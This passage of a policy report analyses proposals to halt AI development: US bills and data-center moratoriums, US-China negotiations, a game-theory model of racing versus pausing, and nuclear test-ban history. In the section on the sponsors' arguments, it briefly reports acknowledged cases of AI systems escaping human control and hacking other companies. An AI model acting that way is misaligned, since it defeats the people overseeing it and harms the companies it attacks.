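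Trump's vocabulary could make the confusion worse. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If voters adopt his usage, a ban on superintelligence will sound to them like a ban on AI. If Trump instead meant the word in its usual sense, the ban would forbid what he most wants the country to build.

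Casar answers the argument about lost benefits by pointing out that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. His answer is fair for existing tools, but not for cures that need a more capable model.

The sponsors answer the charge of speculation with recent events. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked other companies. These incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, though they fall far short of extinction. The office also quotes Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Executives who made such promises will find it awkward to call a mandatory halt unthinkable.

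The sponsors have a weaker answer on China. Their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for mandatory rules, but it doesn't address what would happen if China didn't pause.

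### Why data centers attract more politicians

A data center moratorium is a blunt measure, but it has attracted more politicians than the superintelligence ban. Sanders was the first member of Congress to back one, in late 2025, and most Democrats asked about it at the time rejected the idea, according to Axios. During the 2026 campaign, Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for senator in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, wanted a "pause", and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, wanted a "conditional moratorium".

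New York has gone furthest in restricting new data centers. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that halts new data centers needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the power grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026) reports that the order lasts one year and that industry advocates feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere. By December, a stricter bill from New York legislators was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (2026). Fourteen state legislatures have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Maine's legislators approved a moratorium before New York acted, but their governor vetoed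 it.

The harms of data centers are local and visible, so politicians can explain them to voters without mentioning superintelligence. At the launch of the federal moratorium bill, Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Many politicians used to welcome data centers for the tax revenue and construction jobs, but some have changed their position. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, for example, has revoked tax breaks for data centers.

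Very little of this is support for halting AI. Before the midterm elections, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders' call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, almost none criticized it, and about half did not respond. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Representative Ro Khanna of California supports a pause on data centers in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but did not directly address stopping the technology.

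Hochul's order would hardly slow AI, because a company could build a site just under 50 megawatts in New York or a larger one in another state. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, the smaller site could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about eight months.

Local data center moratoriums outnumber state ones partly because there are so many local governments, so the counts are weak evidence that narrower halts pass more easily. More than 100 communities have adopted a moratorium, but only one state has, and Congress has not come close. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, while governors and state legislators hesitated to follow New York. But the country has more than 20,000 counties and municipalities, so only about half of one percent of them have adopted a moratorium,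 compared with 2% of states. Neither figure measures willingness well, because most towns have never received a proposal for a data center.

### Bills that would not stop anything automatically

Congress has more interest in bills that allow officials to stop a model but don't require them to. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By early December there were three more comprehensive bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

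Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, its one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, likes that it gives companies clear rules, has outsiders check their work and lets states set their own safeguards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.

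Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with five cosponsors, including Trahan and another Republican. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not joined it, though she says they are still talking. The change on state law may be why he hasn't joined, in which case the bill's breadth had little to do with his decision.

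One Republican out of 535 members of Congress is weak evidence, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Milder bills have stalled too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

AI companies say they want legislation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest ones were "clamoring for regulation". But Hashim judged the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers to be much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive had signed Pacing the Frontier less than three months before the draft leaked.

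### The White House Accord

The agreement with the most powerful backers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not stop any AI development. Companies joined Trump in signing this set of voluntary commitments on September 29, 2026. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. SpaceX, which owns xAI, accepted these deadlines, although none of its staff signed Pacing the Frontier.

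| Measure | What it would stop | Main backers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI until rules exist | Sanders, Casar | Introduced |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | New AI data centers | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and nine House cosponsors | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that officials block, and growth beyond any limits they set | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
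| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Schiff | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models that officials block | Trahan | Revised text, talks with Obernolte continue |
| White House Accord | Nothing | Trump and leading AI companies | Signed, voluntary |

Narrower bills do not consistently win more support from politicians. The data center moratorium has more sponsors than any of the three bills on frontier models, but the only Republican sponsor is on the SAFE AI Act. The clearest pattern is among AI companies, whose leaders sign proposals that do not require anything to stop yet.

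The Trump administration has already halted individual AI models, even though the president opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Nolan reports that over the summer, Anthropic had to suspend two new models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law. The Anthropic and OpenAI halts are the only ones the federal government is known to have imposed on AI models, and they were short and covered one or two models each. They are the best evidence in this record that narrow halts are easier to adopt. But officials could use existing export law without a vote in Congress, so they might have chosen narrow halts even if a broader one had been just as popular.

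Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help most of these bills, but Trump could still veto them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes), so supporters would need many Republicans. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far, and reports on the superintelligence ban mention none.

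## Would the United States and China agree more readily to a narrow halt?

If Congress passed a halt, it would bind only companies subject to American law. The AI Futures Project expects that China would then catch up in about a year, and MIRI's 2025 estimate is about six months. China would then take the lead, so a halt that lasts for years needs both governments to agree. Each will weigh what it would give up against its chances of catching the other cheating.

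### What each government would give up

Both governments would give up little at first under a ban on superintelligence, because their companies could keep improving and selling ordinary AI and their armies could keep buying it. They would lose only the chance to build superintelligence later, though Trump thinks that matters most. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. The ban would also be hard to verify, because neither government could tell from outside how close the other's best laboratory was to superintelligence. Both would know how much either could gain by cheating successfully.

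A capability trigger would stop the leading country first. If American models reached the threshold six months before Chinese ones, American companies would have to wait while their rivals caught up. China might welcome that, but the United States would probably insist that both countries stop as soon as either reached the threshold. Each country would also have to let foreign evaluators test its most capable models, including any its armed forces used.

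Under a low compute cap, the United States would lose much of the benefit of having better chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, takes 10,000 H100s less than three days, so either country could train the largest permitted model with a small part of its chips. The United States could still run more copies of existing models. Both countries would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centers, some of which may be used for military or intelligence work. China would also have to declare its chips, which would show American officials how well their export controls had worked.

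A halt on all frontier development, including research, would come closer than a cap to preserving the current ranking. The United States would keep its better models, and China would give up its chance to overtake them. Under a cap alone, Chinese researchers could keep closing the gap with better methods. The broadest halt might therefore suit American strategists better than a low cap would, and Chinese strategists worse. However, American investors would probably lose more than Chinese ones, since so much of the American stock market depends on AI.

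### A game between two states

Critics of a moratorium usually argue that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. After the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of the paper's seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement.

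In their game, a leading state and a following state each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins has no such risk, but moves more slowly. Winning safely is worth 1 point. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control, both lose *C* points. A *C* of 5 means a state considers the catastrophe five times as bad as a safe victory is good.

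A state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is the chance that the state would keep control if it won, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. Each is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state's gain from racing alone depends on *σ*, which measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If *σ* is 0.1, racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, raising its chance of winning to 82%. The payoffs to one state are as follows.

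| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right that each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. When *C* is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so its choice depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause. When *C* is 10, it should pause even if its rival races.

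Roussel and colleagues derive the general conditions. If *L* is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *L* − 1,

which here is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. It should pause alone when

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^((1 − *s*)/*σ*) − 1) × *L* − 1,

which is about 8.9.

Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. With a *W* of 0.7, they are about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers them, because a state that doubts it can win by sprinting has less reason to try. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 brings the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

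Anyone who counts human extinction as the catastrophe would probably put *C* far above 8.9, and the game then implies that the United States should stop today without waiting for China. Such a strong conclusion is a reason to examine the game's assumptions closely.

### Why the game makes pausing look easy

In these equations, one state always builds superintelligence. Even if both pause, one of them still builds it safely and receives the full point. A "pause" in the game is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban. Pausing alone can also make sense, because a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first and sparing the world the risk.

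The payoffs would change under a real ban, in which nobody builds superintelligence if both states stop. Suppose each state values the resulting stalemate at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state that cheats while its rival stops is sure to win, for a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so stopping is at least as good as cheating if *C* is at least 2.3. But if the rival races, stopping is worth −0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is then better by 0.425 however bad the catastrophe would be, because the danger is the same whether one state races or both do.

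A country should then stop alone only if that leads its rival to race more safely or to stop as well. A rival might take more care if it no longer feared losing. If the risk were 10% with one racer and 15% with two, stopping alone would be the better choice once *C* exceeded 8.5.

The adjusted game also gives a rough idea of how breadth matters. Under a ban on superintelligence, a state gives up almost nothing else, while under a frontier halt it also gives up the medical, commercial and military gains from better ordinary AI. The table expresses this loss as a fraction of the value of a safe victory and subtracts it from the payoff of any state that stops. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will also stop.

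| Cost of the halt itself | *C* needed for both to prefer stopping | Confidence needed when *C* is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 76% |

A broad halt is harder to accept, all else being equal, but its inspections may give each government more confidence that the other is complying. If American officials thought China 45% likely to obey a ban on superintelligence alone, they should refuse it. If inspections under a frontier halt raised that likelihood to 70%, they should accept the frontier halt if its burden were 0.1 and refuse it if its burden were 0.2. The narrow ban is easier to agree to only if the two governments can trust each other without much inspection, which they plainly can't, or if the broad halt would burden them heavily.

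The original game also implies that the leading state should be easier to persuade. If it has a 73% chance of winning, it should join a mutual pause when *C* is 0.4, while its rival needs a *C* of 2.8. But the Chinese president has been keener on safeguards than the American president, at least in public. One reason for this difference from the game may be that the game's leader keeps its lead while both states pause, whereas a low compute cap would shrink America's lead.

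Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the new government safety institutes, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, so this is weak evidence about the leaders who would have to agree now. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, hold different beliefs about the danger, and have politicians who worry about the next election. They mention that a lack of verification could defeat a moratorium, but don't include it in their equations.

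Leaders' beliefs about whether they could control a superintelligence may matter most. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, argues that people who expect defection picture a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In its view, nobody is close to controlling a superintelligence, so racing is suicide, and a leader who understood this would want to help enforce a treaty. The adjusted game supports this. The gain from racing against a racer is half the chance of keeping control, so it falls from 0.425 to 0.025 if that chance is 5% instead of 85%.

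But a leader who disagreed about the odds would still be tempted. In that case, the website proposes that the other powers make clear they would use military force if necessary, and compares this to the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025. Such a threat is more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments have agreed

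Stan (2026) writes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

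At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The visit produced a formal dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an incident communication channel that some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

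The two governments used different terms for AI when they described the agreement. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Trump does. The Chinese State Council's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. Negotiators of a superintelligence ban would have to agree on a definition of superintelligence before they could argue about the ban's breadth.

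Bessent hoped to go further at the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, by building the warning channel and exchanging standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the broadcaster Phoenix. Exchanging test standards would help prepare for a capability trigger, because the two countries would have to measure ability in the same way.

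Instead, the announced result was about weapons. Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement is very narrow, since it restricts one use of AI, does not limit development, and does not require either army to let the other check its compliance. Bessent said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, but also that American laboratories had to stay ahead.

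Xi also used the Shenzhen summit to call for the two countries to address AI security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump called AI "almost completely good" and vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of it (CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026)). He seems to object to international rules as such, so he might reject a narrow halt as readily as a broad one if a world body had to enforce it. He may object less to an agreement made directly with Xi.

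Xi's statements don't commit China to a halt either. A government could build superintelligence as fast as possible and still believe it was keeping AI under human control. China also gives up little by recommending caution while its rival is ahead. An offer to let inspectors see its data centers would be better evidence that China is willing to halt, but no report of either summit mentions one.

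Chips remain the hardest subject. Three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug but no settlement of the chip dispute. A compute cap would require the two governments to tell each other how many chips they have, far more than they have been willing to discuss. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

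Other governments have tried to move faster. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits or deadlines. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Apparently, the two governments that matter most can find even an agreement that halts nothing unacceptable, at least when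 others draft it.

### Should the United States stop first?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow AI down and hold talks with China, but they disagree about whether the United States should stop before China agrees to. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He would slow American companies with rules such as his waiting period, seek Chinese cooperation on safety, and keep the export controls that hold China back. He also praised the White House for setting up the incident channel.

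Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years, and that America's lead over China is much shorter. A country with a six-month lead can spend at most six months on extra safety work before it falls behind. Amodei's plan may be enough if the work takes six months, but if it takes five years, the United States would need an agreement with China to cover the remaining four and a half years.

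This is why the project wants to pause AI research first, as a signal to China, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, the United States would fall back on the project's Plan B, resuming development no faster than it had to and trying to slow China down as well.

A pause works as a signal only if China is racing because it distrusts the United States. In the game, this is the case where *C* is 5 and each state would stop if it expected the other to. Chinese leaders who see less danger in AI, as in the case where *C* is 1, would use the pause to catch up. Amodei's worry is reasonable if he has these leaders in mind, and Lifland's plan is reasonable for leaders who race out of distrust. Xi's calls for coordination are consistent with either case, since he would have reason to make them whether he feared AI or only wanted to slow the United States.

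The pause would also reduce the lead that Plan B depends on. If China is six months behind and keeps going, three months of talks would cut the US lead roughly in half. The US government could limit the loss by announcing a deadline in advance, although China might then wait it out. Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead supports trying a pause, because a country with a large lead can pause for longer than one with a six-month lead.

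Some American politicians want a deal with China without a unilateral pause. During Xi's visit, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

### Plan A

The project prefers Plan A, which it published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* reports that under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep making their models more capable, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. They would share everything except the models' weights so that outsiders could check their work, and the plan would spread power among more companies and countries. Lifland would also accept what he calls Plan S, for which he links to MIRI's draft treaty.

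Plan A forbids less than the MIRI draft, because frontier training continues at a controlled speed. That should make it easier for both governments to accept, since neither would have to give up better medicines or ordinary commercial progress. But it may require more openness. American companies would have to show their methods to a rival that the US government accuses of copying American models, and the Chinese government would have to let foreigners examine projects it might prefer to keep secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, knows that governments may not listen but thinks it is still worth recommending "what would actually be good".

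### A limit in gigawatts

A cruder deal would limit how much data center capacity each country may add, measured in gigawatts of power. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger argues that AI that improves itself would need huge additions of computing power, so even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Countries would declare every data center of a gigawatt or more, account for their chips and accept inspections. Wenger borrows this design from nuclear nonproliferation and thinks it would be easier to apply to AI, because satellites can detect such large sites and their heat.

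He thinks both countries would benefit in other ways. China could develop domestic demand and rely less on exports, and the United States could fix its energy policy. He says businesses are years away from making full use of existing models, so a halt would help AI companies by letting their revenue catch up with their spending. He expects share prices to fall but prefers a correction now to a worse one after companies have borrowed more.

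The main political advantage of limiting data center construction is that inspectors would not have to look at anybody's models or code. An official who would never let a foreigner read a laboratory's training data might let one measure its electricity supply. The limit would also appeal to the many Americans who already oppose data centers.

The drawback is that a gigawatt can power an enormous amount of computing. With roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a one-gigawatt site could match Grok 4's training run in about 12 days. A 100-megawatt site, which is far too small for the declaration rule, could do it in about four months. Countries could therefore keep training frontier models and replace old chips with more efficient ones without using more power. Like the American data center moratorium, the limit would slow the growth of computing power, but it would not restrict better methods.

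The two governments would also have to agree on how much each could build. If one country had 30 gigawatts and the other 10, and each could add 10, the leader's advantage would fall from 3:1 to 2:1. If each could add a third of what it had, the advantage would stay at 3:1. The leader would presumably argue for equal percentages, and the follower for equal amounts or a larger share. Wenger would let countries that are further behind build extra capacity to serve their own populations, and China could claim that allowance for its 1.4 billion people.

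## What do past treaties show about narrow and broad bans?

Past treaties give mixed evidence on whether narrower bans are easier to agree on. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for eight years about a ban on nuclear tests. They finished a treaty within a month once they agreed to leave out underground tests, which the Americans thought they could not check without sending inspectors. Underground testing then continued for decades. A similarly narrow ban on human cloning failed, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids a whole class of weapons, has more than 190 members.

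This section uses three cases chosen for their disputes about scope, so it cannot establish how often narrow or broad bans succeed. The cases are more useful for showing why a change in breadth helped or hurt. Two theories from political science suggest what to look for in them.

### Depth and membership

Scholars had noticed that states usually obey treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They suspected that most treaties require little, since a government can keep a perfect record by promising only what it already planned to do. They therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

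Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to equal cuts. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so each country has to threaten longer retaliation. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. They think arms treaties seldom come near the limit of what retaliation could enforce, and note that the SALT II agreement of 1979 let the superpowers' strategic arsenals grow by 50 to 70%.

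Many scholars have concluded that treaties attract fewer members when they are deep, meaning that they require governments to change their behavior a lot. If so, a ban on superintelligence should attract many members now, because nobody can build it yet and the ban would require little change. Once somebody could build it, those governments might discover that they need much harsher penalties than they agreed to.

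*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows that the trade-off between depth and membership depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. If reluctant countries are allowed to do less than keen ones, admitting them need not weaken the rules for everyone else. An AI agreement could use this flexibility to give each country its own data center allowance. But it could not allow even one country to build superintelligence, because a single exception would defeat the agreement's purpose.

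Some evidence also suggests that inspections do not deter countries from joining treaties. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased membership. For AI, Scher and colleagues similarly propose attracting countries with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

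The finding about monitoring may not hold for AI. Environmental inspectors seldom see military secrets, and the study could include only completed treaties, so it left out any talks that collapsed because nobody would accept inspectors.

### What inspectors learn

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer to limit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the need for inspections usually prevents them from agreeing to do so. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may teach them things that would help their country win a war. Suppose inspectors need a 70% chance of catching a violation to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 50% chance would also show them which buildings to bomb. Then no inspection plan would satisfy both governments.

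The theory explains why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared its defenses were.

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, even if it forbids nothing else. But forbidding more can make inspection easier. Coe and Vaynman suggest in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies might then have caught violators without distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones,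 but the economic loss could have been too high for anyone to accept. The AI Futures Project's complete pause is easy to check for the same reason, and it is also expensive.

Several writers on AI expect this trade-off to matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes seriously the objection that openness could reveal weaknesses to an adversary, but still favors negotiation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* names a lack of political will and the loss of privacy as the likely obstacles to inspecting military factories under an AI agreement.

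### Three treaties on nuclear tests

Talks on a test ban began in 1955. The United States insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which the Soviets rejected as espionage, according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy and Premier Nikita Khrushchev settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty also drew an obvious line between legal and illegal tests, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions for successful arms control.

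Both theories fit this outcome. Leaving out underground tests avoided the inspections the Soviets feared, but it also made the treaty shallow, because the superpowers could keep testing underground. About three-quarters of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. The US State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concedes that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". The treaty did reduce radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, and it may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, since underground tests are much more expensive.

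In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit applied only from March 31, 1976, so each country had almost 21 months to test larger weapons first, according to the treaty text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Neither ratified the treaty for many years, though both announced in 1976 that they would observe it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They then conducted hundreds of smaller tests.

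A ceiling is harder to check than a ban in one respect, because monitors have to measure an explosion as well as detect it. The same bomb shakes the ground more in hard rock than in soft rock. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable violations, while many seismologists thought it had misjudged the geology. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with making ratification possible. New verification rules followed in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

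The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, but it still isn't in force. The main obstacle is now ratification rather than verification. About 300 stations monitor for explosions and sample the air, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the network's record. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026), the treaty cannot take effect until 180 days after every country on a fixed list has ratified it. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

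| Treaty | What it forbids | In force | Testing that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | October 1963 | Underground tests of any size, and atmospheric tests by France and China, which did not join |
| 1974 | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | December 1990, though both sides said they would observe it from 1976 | Smaller underground tests |
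| 1996 | All nuclear explosions | No | Tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea from 2006 to 2017 |

The five oldest nuclear powers had all declared a halt to testing by the end of 1996. They kept their weapons, though, and could still study them with computers and with experiments that cause no nuclear explosion.

The comprehensive ban forbids more than the earlier treaties, and it also needs far more countries to ratify it. The 1963 treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect, while any of 44 governments can hold up the 1996 treaty, so it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to the ban's breadth. An AI treaty could avoid depending on so many governments by taking effect once the United States and China had ratified it. MIRI's draft would build its coalition around those two countries and add others over time.

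The history of nuclear test bans gives only modest support to the hope that a narrow AI ban would lead to a broader one, because 33 years passed between the partial ban of 1963 and the comprehensive one. When other countries proposed in 1988 to extend the partial ban to all tests, the United States strongly opposed the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)*. The partial ban may even have slowed progress, since the public had less reason to protest once the fallout had diminished.

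Baker is more hopeful about inspections. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends that governments start with a limited system for AI chips, designed so that they can expand it quickly. His history also includes a warning about hidden data centers. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon at secret sites while inspectors were visiting the declared ones.

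Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 treaty in support of their cap on training, but the 1974 treaty is a closer match because it also sets a numerical limit. It suggests that two rivals may respect a limit for years before they can verify it properly, at least if the limit allows most of what they want to do. A low compute cap would not allow that. The two kinds of limit also differ because a fixed amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year, while a kiloton did the same damage in 1990 as in 1974.

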